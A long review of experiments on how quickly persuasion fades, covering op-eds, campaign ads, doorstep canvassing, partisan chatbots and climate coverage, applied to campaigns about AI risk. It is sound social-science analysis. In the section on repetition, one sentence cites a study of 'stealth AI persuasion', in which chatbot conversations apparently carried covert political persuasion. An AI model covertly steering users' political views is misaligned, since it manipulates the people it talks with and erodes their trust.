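*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Reading a pessimistic statement about AI and automation raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. A balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points, but people who read a balanced or optimistic statement were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition on the subject. A message can therefore increase support for action while making people less willing to take part in the same session,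 and a follow-up that measured only support would miss this.

Effects on people's plans for their own jobs also vary. Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, told German workers how much of their job a machine could do. Among those in highly automatable jobs, this raised the stated likelihood of taking further training by 4.6 percentage points. Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, told American workers the average risk that people in their occupation expected, and found no significant effect on their intentions to retrain. Workers who learned that this risk was much higher than they had thought did want higher taxes, by about 4 percentage points in the most extreme group. They stated this preference moments after alarming news about their own jobs, so it may partly reflect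 the alarm, and it would be useful to know whether they still held it a month later.

Some beliefs about AI and jobs hardly change, even at first. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Americans read that AI would threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Political scientist Anil Menon concluded that beliefs about automation risk are "stubborn". When the immediate effect is this weak, a follow-up survey would need a very large sample to measure how much of it lasts.

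Recent experiments have not filled the gap. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed short videos about AI to 2,000 American and British managers and questioned them after viewing. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a plan to show 1,500 people videos about how technology can replace or complement workers. The plan includes an index of support for regulating AI, which would be especially relevant here, but no later survey. Adding one would cost relatively little, since the researchers have already designed the videos and questions.

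Research on employers has a similar limit. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) estimates how giving German tax-advisory firms information about automation affected their employment plans and financial expectations. What the firms later do may differ. For example, a firm may believe that AI will change its work and still need to replace an employee who leaves.

People also often do much less than they say they will, even when they can act immediately. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, about 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so when the survey ended with a link to it. If the researchers had counted signatures a month later and found no effect, they would have needed to ask about participants' opinions again to learn whether those had faded.

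## Partisan news about breaking up technology companies, one week later

In July 2021, Baum and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments on whether the US government should break up large technology companies. The issue is fairly close to AI regulation because it also concerns how far the government should restrain powerful technology firms. The researchers showed people news from MSNBC, a left-leaning cable channel, or Fox News, a right-leaning one, then asked for their opinions immediately and again about a week later.

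In the text experiment, 3,816 people read two articles. A random third got articles in MSNBC's format that supported breaking up technology companies, another third got articles in Fox's format that opposed it, and the control group read about grocery shopping. The MSNBC and Fox pairs each had one article on market power and one on online misinformation. In the video experiment, 3,367 people watched a clip from MSNBC or Fox, or a Food Network clip about making a fried chicken sandwich.

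Participants then chose which of nine listed companies they wanted federal regulators to break up. They also answered broader questions about technology companies, and the researchers combined these answers into an index of general attitudes.

Baum and colleagues chose an issue on which leaders within each party disagree, because people are less likely to have fixed opinions about it. As with Margalit and Raviv's experiment, the results may not apply to AI if it becomes a partisan issue.

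### How much remained

| Message | Immediate effect (number of companies) | Effect about a week later | Retention | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSNBC video | +0.485 | +0.229 | 47% | 13% to 79% |
| Fox video | −0.307 | −0.113 | 37% | −26% to 86% |
| MSNBC articles | +0.171 | +0.241 | 141% | 40% to over 500% |
| Fox articles | −0.206 | near zero | about 0% | not available |

The intervals are rough calculations from the published margins of error, assuming that the errors in the two waves correlate at 0.5.

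Retention ranges from about 0% to 141%, even though the issue, the month and the delay were the same. A true retention of 50% for every message would fit all four rows, so the differences don't require an explanation such as MSNBC's articles being unusually memorable. Even the Fox articles fit, because half of their initial effect is only 0.10 companies, and the margin of error at follow-up was probably about 0.2. For the same reason, the table provides little evidence on whether the effects of video last longer than those of text. Retention was higher for video than for text with Fox, but lower with MSNBC.

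Comparing the MSNBC and Fox groups directly gives a steadier estimate of retention because the initial effect is larger. In the video experiment, the gap between them was 0.79 companies at first and 0.34 a week later, so 43% of it remained, with an interval of about 23% to 62%. In the text experiment, about 64% remained, with a much wider interval. Retention of about half after a week seems a reasonable summary of both experiments, but the true figure could easily be a quarter or two thirds.

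Some news effects fade much faster. Coppock describes an experiment in which news that presented European Union enlargement as a strategic game raised political cynicism by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. A week later, the difference was 0.02 points, about 5% of the original effect.

Only 38% of people in the text experiment and 54% in the video experiment completed the follow-up. Baum and colleagues found that dropout was not systematically related to the message people had seen and did not greatly change the sample's demographics. However, the immediate effects seem to include people who never came back, since their margins of error are much narrower than those at follow-up. If the MSNBC articles had initially moved the people who returned by 0.30 companies rather than 0.171, for example, retention of the effect would be 80% instead of 141%.

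How much of the effect lasted also depends heavily on the outcome measured. Right after the video, 64% of people who had watched Fox wanted to break up at least one company, compared with 77% of the control group. A week later, the figures were 75% and 77%. The gap had shrunk from 13 points to 2, so about 15% of the effect remained. For the same video, 37% of the effect on the number of companies people wanted to break up remained.

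The MSNBC video did not raise the share of people who wanted to break up at least one company. Right after watching it, 76% did, slightly fewer than in the control group. The video seems to have worked mainly by getting people who already supported a breakup to name more companies. This could matter a lot for a campaign, because someone who wants to break up four companies instead of two still has only one vote. An experiment on AI should therefore report how many people support a law at all, as well as how strict they want it to be.

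### Whether specific choices last longer

Baum and colleagues suggest that shifts in specific policy choices, such as which companies to break up, last longer than shifts in general attitudes. They point out that in both experiments, MSNBC's effect on the number of companies participants wanted to break up was still statistically significant a week later, while the effects on the general index were not. If the same holds for AI, support for a particular law could outlast general worry, which would help AI campaigns.

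But the general index actually had the higher retention in the video experiment.

| Message | Retention, number of companies | Retention, general index |
|---|---|---|
| MSNBC video | 47% | 78% |
| Fox video | 37% | 55% |

These figures are too noisy to show that shifts in general attitudes last longer, but they don't show the reverse. The MSNBC articles initially moved the index by only 0.03 standard deviations, too little to calculate reliably what share of the shift remained a week later.

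The statistician Andrew Gelman warns about this kind of inference in *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*. One result can be significant and another not, even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Judging by the margins of error, the MSNBC video initially moved the number of companies by about a third of a standard deviation, but the index by only about a ninth. The larger effect could shrink by half and still be distinguishable from zero, while the smaller one would be hard to detect after any decline.

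To test the idea properly, researchers would need to calculate retention for both outcomes among the same returning participants, along with the margin of error for the difference. Until someone does, a campaign should not assume that support for a specific AI law will fade more slowly than concern about AI.

### One article or two

Most people who hear a campaign's arguments hear them more than once. Baum and colleagues tested repeated exposure in an earlier experiment on legalizing marijuana, run in November 2017. They did not preregister the analysis. The experiment had three waves about a week apart, with 7,385 people in the first, 4,886 in the second and 4,501 in the third.

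In each of the first two waves, participants read an MSNBC article in favour of legalization, a Fox article against it, or an article about grocery shopping. The researchers let a random half of participants choose their article and assigned one to the rest. Participants read no article in the third wave.

Among people who read an assigned article in the first week and chose their own in the second, the Fox article initially moved opinions against legalization by 0.133 standard deviations. The effect was about the same after one week and reached 0.211 after two, or 159% of its initial size. The intervals around the first and last figures overlap heavily, so the increase is probably noise. The articles people chose in the second week could also have changed the effect, although the first article made no significant difference to their choice. MSNBC's effect was not distinguishable from zero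 in any wave.

To study repetition, the researchers looked at the 1,192 people who were assigned an article in both weeks. With three possible articles each week, there were nine combinations of at most 148 people each. The researchers found no reliable sign that two articles from the same outlet had more effect than one. But the interval for the effect of two Fox articles ran from −4.97 to 5.65 times the effect of one, so the data are compatible with a second article doubling the effect, adding nothing or causing a strong backlash.

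In a 2020 draft, Baum and colleagues interpreted these data as "slight moderation", meaning that repetition, if anything, weakened the effect. In the published paper, they conclude only that the estimates are too noisy to tell whether repetition changed the effect, which is much easier to defend.

### Why testing repetition takes so many people

To find out whether two articles persuade more than one, a researcher has to detect only what the second article adds. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

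n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / d)²

Here d is the difference the researcher wants to detect and SD is the standard deviation of people's answers. The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| What the second article adds | Difference to detect (SD) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| As much as the first | 0.133 | about 890 |
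| Half as much | 0.067 | about 3,500 |
| A quarter as much | 0.033 | about 14,000 |

The number rises so quickly because d is squared. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people, all of whom have to complete the second survey. In the marijuana experiment, about a third did not, and at that rate a researcher would need to recruit roughly one and a half times as many.

Baum and colleagues estimate that a test with three groups would need 12,146 people, who would read two articles about groceries, one about groceries and then one from Fox, or two from Fox. Adding two similar MSNBC groups raises the total to 20,244, and using all nine combinations raises it to 36,439. Each total requires about 4,050 people per group, even if the second article adds as much as the first, which the researchers think is unlikely. That is around four and a half times the number from the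 simple formula, presumably because they allow for more sources of error. A simpler design might therefore need fewer people than they estimate, but probably not if the second article adds much less than the first.

Stronger messages would help, since doubling every effect cuts the required sample to a quarter. Baum and colleagues doubt that messages can be made much stronger, because they had already designed theirs to be as persuasive as possible. Asking participants for their opinions before the first message is probably more practical. If those answers correlate at 0.7 with later ones, adjusting for them cuts the required sample by about half.

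An article may work less well on people who have already read a similar one. Testing this requires comparing the article's effect on people who are new to the argument with its effect on people who have heard it. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), Gelman explains why such comparisons need so many people. With N people split evenly between a message and a control, the standard error of the average effect is 2 × SD / √N. Comparing the effects in two halves of the sample doubles the standard error to 4 × SD / √N, because the comparison combines four smaller averages. If the difference between the effects is also half the size of the average effect, the ratio of signal to noise is one quarter as large, and restoring it takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

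The figure of 16 depends on the assumed size of the difference. If a message has no effect on people who have heard the argument before, the original sample is enough. But under Gelman's assumption, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting the difference. The estimates that do reach significance are, on average, more than three times too large, which is a good reason to be cautious when a small study reports a strong effect of repetition.

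### What other experiments found about repetition

One small study did report such an effect. In *The Effects of Repetitive News Framing on Political Opinions over Time*, Lecheler, Keer and colleagues (2015) showed 296 Dutch adults news articles that stressed either the advantages or the disadvantages of spending more on care for elderly people. Some participants read one article and others read four over two weeks. The researchers measured the effect as the difference in opinion between those who read the positive version and those who read the negative one. Four articles had a stronger and longer-lasting effect than one. According to a summary in *Communication Currents*, the effect of a single article was gone after six weeks, but the effect of four remained.

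About 94% of participants completed the final survey, but each group had only 63 to 87 people. Timing may also explain part of the result. At the six-week survey, the single-article group had read its article six weeks earlier, while the repeated group had read its last one only four weeks earlier, so the study can't separate the effect of more articles from the effect of a more recent one.

Lecheler and de Vreese had found less benefit in a larger experiment with 1,324 people, reported in *What a difference a day makes?* (2013). Repetition did not systematically strengthen the effect on opinions, although it could when the exposures were close together. Baum and colleagues also mention the political scientist Matthew Levendusky's finding that a second exposure to like-minded partisan news had a further effect, but a smaller one than the first.

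Repeating a message may make its effect last longer without making it larger. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* compared one message about climate change with three in a five-wave study of 2,588 people. Three messages were no more persuasive than one, but a week after treatment, 83% of their effect remained, compared with 32% for a single message. After eight weeks, this advantage had disappeared, and only 6% to 8% of people remained persuaded in either group. If AI messages work similarly, a campaign would gain more by repeating its arguments in the weeks before a vote than months earlier.

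Repetition can also put people off. In an experiment with 845 people and five climate messages, So and Song found that repeated exposure increased persuasion among people who already favoured the message. According to a summary from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, apparently of the same experiment, people who were biased against scientific authority found repeated messages tiring and harder to understand, and became less likely to support action on climate change. An average across everyone could hide both reactions, and the number of messages that works best for supporters of AI regulation may be too many for sceptics.

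Effects also show little sign of accumulating outside surveys. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), people whose past chatbot use gave more openings for persuasion averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest openings, but the effect on their views was no larger.

If a campaign doesn't need to know exactly what each extra message adds, it could randomly assign some people to its full series of messages and others to none, then survey both groups close to the vote. The effect of the whole series is probably larger than the difference between one message and two, so the campaign could detect it with fewer people. It would learn whether the series works, but not whether half as many messages would have worked as well.

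## Op-eds, television ads and doorstep conversations: the usual decay benchmarks

Few AI experiments include a follow-up, so anyone planning a campaign about AI risk has to use a decay rate from research on other political messages, where rates vary widely. Readers of newspaper opinion pieces kept about half of their change in views after a month, but television ads for a Texas governor had no measurable effect after a week. A planner who assumed the first rate when the second applied would greatly overestimate how long the campaign's effect would last.

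### Half after ten days

Much of the case for "about half" rests on the experiment in which Coppock saw an effect drop by day 10 and then level off, which Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) describe in full in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*. They paid 3,571 Mechanical Turk workers one dollar per survey. A control group of 622 read no op-ed, and everyone else read one of five real op-eds arguing for libertarian positions, with the publication's logo and layout intact. Senator Rand Paul, for example, called for a flat income tax of about 14%, and another op-ed proposed replacing the government's health service for veterans with vouchers. Reading took two to four minutes on average.

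The op-eds had large immediate effects on opinions, averaging 0.52 standard deviations according to *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, which corrects several figures in the article's text. An effect of that size would raise agreement with an author from 50% in the control group to about 70% among readers. After 10 days 84% of participants came back, and after 30 days 69% did. Both times, the effects were about half their original size, or roughly 0.26 standard deviations.

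The flat stretch between day 10 and day 30 is encouraging for a campaign, but it does not show that the remaining half of the effect is permanent. Judging by the published standard errors, the average effect on day 30 has a margin of error of about 0.06 standard deviations, so the effect could have fallen from 0.26 to 0.20 over those 20 days and still looked flat. At that rate, its half-life would be about 53 days, and less than 0.03 would remain six months after reading. If the effect had levelled off, 0.26 would remain. Either is possible, because the last survey took place on day 30.

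Coppock and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,181 people who work in politics, the media, law or finance, including congressional staff. The immediate effect was smaller, averaging 0.28 standard deviations, and again about half remained after ten days. This is relevant to persuading policymakers about AI, but only about 7% of the people invited took part, and they may be unusually willing to read an argument.

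The other common source for "about half" is Coppock's pooled set of 18 experiments, which covers 60 comparisons between a message and a control. On average, about half of the initial effect remained after ten days. The op-ed experiment is one of the 18, so the two results are not independent. Fifteen experiments used Mechanical Turk workers and three used nationally representative samples. The set covered topics such as the minimum wage and capital punishment and included a replication of an earlier experiment on cues from party leaders.

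Retention averages half but varies widely. Coppock also reviews earlier work, including an experiment in which Tewksbury and colleagues had people read a news story for or against regulating hog farms. Support for regulation differed by 24.1 percentage points between the two groups at first and by 25.2 points three weeks later, a retention of 105%. The effect may have lasted because most people probably have no firm opinion on hog farms and hear little more about them in the following weeks.

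Retention can also vary within a single experiment. Lecheler and de Vreese showed people news that stressed the economic benefits of admitting Bulgaria and Romania to the European Union. Support initially rose by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. The effect was 0.93 after a day, 1.35 after a week and 0.81 after two weeks. They would have reported 123% retention if their only follow-up had been at one week, and 74% if it had been at two weeks.

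### Television ads

The evidence for fast decay comes mainly from election advertising. In January 2006, the campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry let researchers randomize the start dates and volume of his television ads in 18 of the state's media markets. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports on about $2 million of television and radio advertising and a daily telephone poll of roughly 1,000 registered voters. Because the ads started in different weeks in different places, the researchers could separate the effect of one week's ads from that of the previous week's.

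The ads raised Perry's vote share by 4.73 percentage points in the week they aired, but the effect was −0.17 points the week after, so retention was about zero. These figures, from Washington Monthly (2012), are per 1,000 gross rating points, or about ten viewings per household. Gerber and colleagues interviewed voters again about a month after the ads ended. The effect had vanished by the March primary, according to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*.

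With only 18 randomized markets, the margin of error on the second week's figure is probably at least a couple of points, so some of the effect may have survived. But the comparison may understate the early drop, because the 4.73 points already include some fading. Many of these voters had last seen the ad a day or more before their interview, whereas survey experiments measure the starting effect within minutes.

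The main Perry ad also contained hardly any argument. It showed Texan landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry said how proud he was of the state. An ad that gave reasons for regulating AI may therefore have a longer-lasting effect than the Texas ad did.

Weekly figures cannot show how quickly an effect falls within the week. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated daily decay from about 12,000 telephone interviews during the 2000 presidential campaign. They did not follow anyone over time, since each day's interviews were with different people. Instead, they matched each person to the ads that had run in their area over the previous six weeks, and estimated how much weight each day's ads needed to predict that person's choice of candidate:

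Effect of ads = I × [w(0)A(0) + w(1)A(1) + … + w(42)A(42)]

Here A(t) is one candidate's advertising advantage, on a log scale, t days before the interview, I is the effect of an ad on the day it runs, and w(t) is the share of that effect left after t days.

Hill and colleagues give a half-life of about four days, but this estimate depends heavily on the shape they assume for the decay curve, w(t). Constant proportional decay gave 11 days, while a power curve, which drops fast and then flattens, gave two. The two-day estimate is consistent with w(t) = (1 + t)^−0.62.

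| Days since the ad | Left under constant proportional decay | Left under the power curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 51% |
| 7 | 64% | 28% |
| 10 | 53% | 23% |
| 42 | 7% | 10% |

The two curves nearly agree at six weeks, but after one week, one leaves more than twice as much of the effect as the other. The curve that falls quickly and then flattens fits the data slightly better. Its half-life is uncertain, ranging from about one day to about seven when the exponent moves one standard error in either direction.

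This makes it risky to quote the four-day half-life by itself. If the effect kept halving every four days, 0.07% of it would remain after six weeks, about a hundredth of what Hill and colleagues estimate. A small remainder can matter if a campaign advertises steadily. Hill and colleagues calculate that about half of the ads' effect on election day came from ads in the final week and half from the remaining effect of ads from the previous five weeks.

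The effects of ads in the 2006 races for governor, the Senate and the House faded faster, with a half-life of one to two days and no sign of an effect after about five days. Few of these races had much early advertising, so a small lasting effect would have been hard to detect. Data from the 2012 presidential election gave a half-life of about three days, also with a wide margin of error.

Candidates decide where and when to advertise, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment. Heavy advertising tends to coincide with phone calls and home visits, and Hill and colleagues could only adjust for these statistically. But their results are more believable because ads did not predict the preferences of the roughly 7% of people who watched no television news, and because county election results showed the same pattern as the interviews. Per viewing, ads on the day before the election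 had about 28 times as much effect on votes as ads from the previous six weeks. A message that fades within days can still change votes if people see it just before they vote.

*“Outside Lobbying” over the Airwaves* (2021), the first field experiment to test issue ads, found little sign that their effects last longer than those of candidate ads. Researchers randomly assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of interest-group ads about either immigration or discrimination against transgender people. They surveyed voters while the ads were running, one day after they stopped or three days after. Three of the four ads had minimal influence on opinions, and the effect of the fourth decayed within a day. Voters remembered a fact from one of the ads, which suggests that people can remember what an ad told them without staying persuaded.

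### Conversations at the door and with chatbots

The best-known example of lasting persuasion comes from doorstep canvassing. In 2015, volunteers and staff from two LGBT organisations went door to door in Miami to reduce prejudice against transgender people. In conversations of about ten minutes, they asked residents to explain their views, recall a time when someone had judged them for being different, and consider whether that experience helped them understand what transgender people go through.

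Researchers had already recruited 1,825 registered voters through an apparently unrelated survey and randomly assigned them to this conversation or to one about recycling. Many people were out or did not answer the door. To avoid comparing people who answer with people who don't, the researchers compared only the 501 people across both groups who came to the door. They surveyed these people after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months. The conversations raised warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the people who had them were still more accepting than the recycling group after three months.

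The first survey came three days after the conversation, so nobody knows how much of the effect had already faded by then. This matters when comparing the result with the op-ed experiment. If Coppock and colleagues had first surveyed their readers on day 10, they would have found an effect that barely changed over the next 20 days and might have concluded that op-eds persuade people permanently.

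The evidence that the conversations changed policy opinions is weaker. The researchers found no effect on support for a law against discrimination after three days or three weeks. They suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know what "transgender" meant, so they defined it in the question from the six-week survey onwards. With the definition, the effect was 0.36 points at six weeks and 0.30 points at three months, on a scale from −3 to +3. The margin of error on the three-month figure is about 0.30, so the lasting effect could be anything from almost nothing to 0.6 points.

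The content of the conversation seems to matter a lot. In three later experiments, 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places. Canvassers who used only arguments had no effect on voters' views about unauthorized immigrants, but otherwise identical conversations in which both people also shared personal stories did change them. The Miami result therefore may not apply to an AI campaign that sends volunteers out with a list of arguments.

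The effects of brief chats with AI systems about the other political party have faded much faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 1,104 Democrats to chat with a bot that either represented a typical Republican or discussed cats and dogs. Chatting with the Republican bot raised warmth towards Republicans by 0.46 standard deviations. A week later the effect was 0.05, about 11% of its original size, and was no longer statistically significant. Pooling this experiment with an earlier one gives an effect of 0.12 after a week, roughly a quarter of the immediate effects.

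Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) found in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* that most effects of a political conversation with a chatbot had disappeared when participants were surveyed again at least four weeks later. In the experiment, 1,983 Americans discussed a political issue with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. When the bot agreed with them, people felt 4.3 points warmer towards the other party if the bot claimed to belong to that party rather than their own. In the second survey, which 82% of participants answered, this difference was no longer detectable.

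One effect did last. People whose own party's bot had disagreed with them still saw a wider gap between their views and their party's, by 3.9 points compared with 5.4 at first. Beliefs about how far away the other party's views were had initially shifted more, by 11.3 points, but that shift was not detectable at the follow-up. The lasting effect may therefore be partly due to chance, and it is weak evidence that beliefs outlast feelings.

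The most recent pooled estimate for this kind of message comes from Holliday and colleagues' meta-analysis of 77 treatments from 25 published studies. MindBlog's *Why depolarization is hard* (2025) quotes its main result, an average improvement of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which decays within two weeks. The Miami conversations also changed feelings towards a group, but that change lasted for months, so something else about the conversations must explain the difference.

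### Why some effects last longer

Fairly good evidence suggests that the effects of new information last longer than those of a reminder. Coppock took this idea from an existing theory and tested it across the 18 experiments. A research report on whether capital punishment works counts as information, while asking people how close they feel to other Americans only reminds them of an existing identity. Informative messages kept more of their effect, but this finding comes from comparing different experiments, mostly on different topics. A stronger test would randomly give people either new information or a reminder about the same issue, with similar immediate effects, and then follow both groups.

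Coppock and colleagues used the same idea to explain, after seeing their results, why the effect levelled off after day 10. They had expected it to keep falling and write that the pattern surprised them. They suggested that the op-eds had worked partly as a reminder, which wore off, and partly as information, which stayed. This is plausible, but they did not measure the two parts separately.

New information does not guarantee a lasting effect either. Lira Luttges and colleagues found that their political bots differed from the control bots more in the information they gave than in their friendliness, yet most of the warmth they produced was gone within a week.

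People may also keep a new opinion for longer if they have thought hard about it. Hill and colleagues review laboratory experiments that made persuasion last longer by, for example, having participants write out their reactions to a message. They also describe a study by Chong and Druckman of arguments about urban growth. After 21 days, most people's opinions had largely returned to where they started, except in a small group who scored highest on a test of how inclined people are to think arguments through. This is only partial evidence that thinking hard makes opinions last, because Chong and Druckman could not assign this trait at random, so people who scored highest may differ in other ways too.

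The Miami canvassers also tried to get people to think actively. The researchers cite laboratory evidence that active thinking makes persuasion last, but they did not test conversations without it and acknowledge that they cannot be certain why the effect lasted.

How long an effect lasts may also depend on how people store opinions. Some people may update a running judgement each time they hear something new, which psychologists call online processing. They can then forget an argument and still keep the opinion they formed from it. Others may work out an opinion only when asked, using whatever comes to mind, so an argument stops affecting their opinion once they have forgotten it.

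Researchers have tested this explanation more directly than most of the others. Lodge and colleagues gave people a list of fictional candidates' positions in one sitting and later asked what they thought of the candidates. Their judgements reflected the whole list, including positions they could no longer recall, as expected if they had kept a running judgement. Mitchell repeated the procedure over several weeks, revealing one position a week, and each week's new position dominated people's judgements. They had kept a running judgement but did not use it much. A campaign also reaches people over weeks, so Mitchell's result is probably the better guide to how people respond to one.

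Neither of the television-ad studies observed how voters stored their opinions. Gerber and colleagues infer from the rapid decay that the Texas ads worked as a temporary reminder. Hill and colleagues predicted that most of the effect would fade fast and a little would last, and they found this in the presidential race. They had not predicted that ads in lesser races would have larger effects that faded faster. They suggest that voters care less about those races and so rely more on whatever they remember, but say this needs further field testing.

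The idea that shifts in opinion about issues last longer than shifts in opinion about candidates is also mostly an after-the-fact explanation. It fits the contrast between the op-eds and the Texas ads, but the op-eds also contained far more argument, and researchers paid people to read them. The issue-ad experiment used television ads about issues instead of candidates, and the one persuasive ad still lost its effect within a day. This suggests that format and attention matter more than subject, though a single ad is weak evidence.

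### Which benchmarks resemble messages about AI risk

| Message | Outcome | Time since message | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper op-eds | Policy opinions | 10 days | about 50% |
| Newspaper op-eds | Policy opinions | 30 days | about 50% |
| Messages in 18 survey experiments | Mostly policy opinions | 10 days | about 50% on average |
| News for or against regulating hog farms | Support for regulation | 3 weeks | 105% |
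| News about breaking up technology companies | Number of companies to break up | 1 week | 43% (video), 64% (articles) |
| Party leaders' positions | Policy opinions | 3 days | 48% |
| One message about climate change | Climate attitudes | 1 week | 32% |
| TV ads for the governor of Texas | Candidate preference | 1 week | about 0% |
| TV ads, 2000 presidential race | Candidate preference | 6 weeks | 5% to 10% |
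| TV ads, 2006 state and congressional races | Candidate preference | 1 to 2 days | 50% |
| The one persuasive TV issue ad | Policy opinions | 1 day | little or none |
| Chat with a bot from the other party | Warmth towards that party | 1 week | 11%, or about 25% pooled |
| Doorstep conversation | Acceptance of transgender people | 3 months | unknown, but still clearly above the control group |

The op-eds are the closest match for a full-length article about regulating AI. They were real articles that argued for a policy, and participants spent long enough on them to follow the argument. The news about technology companies is closer in subject than the op-eds and includes video. These rows suggest that about half of an article's immediate effect on policy opinions might remain after a week or ten days, though as little as a quarter or as much as two thirds would not be surprising. Of these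 messages, only the op-eds have a 30-day result, and no row gives a reliable figure for an article after six months.

The hog farm story also concerned regulating an industry that most people know little about. But people now hear about AI constantly, and many will come across other arguments about it before a follow-up survey, so retention will probably be well below 100%.

A short video about AI risk that someone sees while scrolling is more like a television issue ad than an op-ed. A campaign that relies on such videos should probably assume that most of any effect will fade within days unless it keeps showing them. A longer video that people choose to watch to the end, and that explains an argument they have not heard before, might have an effect that lasts as long as an op-ed's.

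A public talk is harder to match to one of these benchmarks, but it is probably closer to a long article than to a doorstep conversation. The Miami canvassers drew each person into talking about their own experience, whereas most people at an event like the one at Harvard only listen. Organisers of a talk should therefore not count on an effect that lasts three months.

Almost all of these rows measure opinions about policies, candidates or groups of people, and none measures how likely people think a disaster is. The closest evidence is the recession experiment, in which most of the shift had faded after nine days. But a random number in a question caused that shift, so it may be a poor guide to the effect of an article.

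## Climate science coverage: gains worn down by time and opposing opinion

Most of the experiments above gave people an argument and then showed them nothing more before the next survey. A campaign about AI risk will have opponents, so some people who read its article will later read a rebuttal. Climate change is a useful comparison because researchers have shown people accurate science coverage, followed it with sceptical material, and then measured their views again.

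Climate change and AI risk are both technical dangers that most people cannot assess for themselves. In both cases the worst harm seems far off, and preventing it would mean restraining profitable industries. But American political parties have fought over climate change for decades. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research centre, cites Gallup polls in which the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worry a great deal about it grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017. Climate scientists also overwhelmingly agree that humans are warming the planet, while AI researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

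These two differences have opposite effects on how persuasive a rebuttal about AI might be. Republican readers may welcome a climate-sceptical article because it fits their party's position, and rebuttals about AI do not yet have much partisan support of this kind. But a rebuttal about AI can quote a researcher as eminent as the one in the original article, and there is no expert consensus to set against it. It is hard to guess which difference matters more.

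### Four surveys and several sequences of articles

Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) ran the main experiment on this question, described in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*. They surveyed Americans online four times during autumn 2020, and 2,898 people took part in the fourth survey. The first survey recorded people's existing views. In the second, some participants read real news articles about climate science, while a control group read about unrelated subjects. In the third, the researchers varied what people read, and in the fourth, people only answered questions.

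The different sequences make it possible to separate the causes of a decline.

| Second survey | Third survey | What the sequence helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated articles | Unrelated articles | What people think without any climate articles |
| Climate science | Unrelated articles | How much of the effect fades with time |
| Climate science | Sceptical opinion | How much more an opposing argument removes |
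| Climate science | Coverage of party conflict | Whether news about the political fight also removes some |
| Climate science | Climate science | What a second set of science articles adds |

The researchers asked factual questions about whether climate change is happening and whether humans cause it, and policy questions, including whether the government should do more. Right after reading the science coverage, people answered the factual questions more accurately and supported government action more. This was true even of Republicans and of people who had rejected human-caused climate change beforehand.

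Both effects then faded, even when the researchers showed participants no sceptical article. Policy support faded along with factual accuracy, so this experiment gives a campaign no reason to expect that support for action will survive after people forget the facts behind it. A campaign might have hoped for this because Baum and colleagues suggest that specific policy choices outlast general attitudes.

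Sceptical opinion articles weakened the effects further. Porter said in GW Today's *Study*, a university news report on the experiment, that these articles left the benefits of science coverage "all but eliminated". Republicans were more likely than Democrats to express disbelief in the scientific consensus after reading them. Republicans therefore responded to both kinds of article, which suggests that partisans are more persuadable than their reputation implies, but also that their views are easily reversed.

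Coverage of the conflict between the parties did not weaken the effects of science coverage. This is mildly reassuring for AI, because it suggests that one news story about politicians arguing does less damage than one that argues against the science. But an experiment lasting a few months at most could easily miss harm that party conflict does over years. *Party cues in the news* links growing Republican scepticism about climate change to a backlash against what Democratic politicians said in the news.

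Wood concluded that people need to hear accurate information about climate change repeatedly, because the effect of a single message fades quickly. The experiment with one or three climate messages described earlier also found a benefit from repetition, although that benefit was gone after eight weeks. A second set of articles probably renews the effect without making it permanent.

### Small effects to begin with

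Fading matters more when the initial effect is small, as it usually is for climate messages. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. A megastudy tests many messages in one experiment, with the same questions and the same kind of participants, which makes their effects easier to compare than results from separate studies. Six of the messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none of the ten increased donations to environmental causes.

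One might have expected more from the strategies that researchers cite most. Voelkel and colleagues had already repeated three highly cited strategies in five smaller studies, with 3,216 people in total, and found limited evidence that they worked. The results varied little between Democrats and Republicans. According to *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, a summary by the Canadian science communication group ScienceUpFirst, the most successful message combined the scientific consensus with a warning about fake debates meant to undermine it. An appeal to protect the purity of American land also did well.

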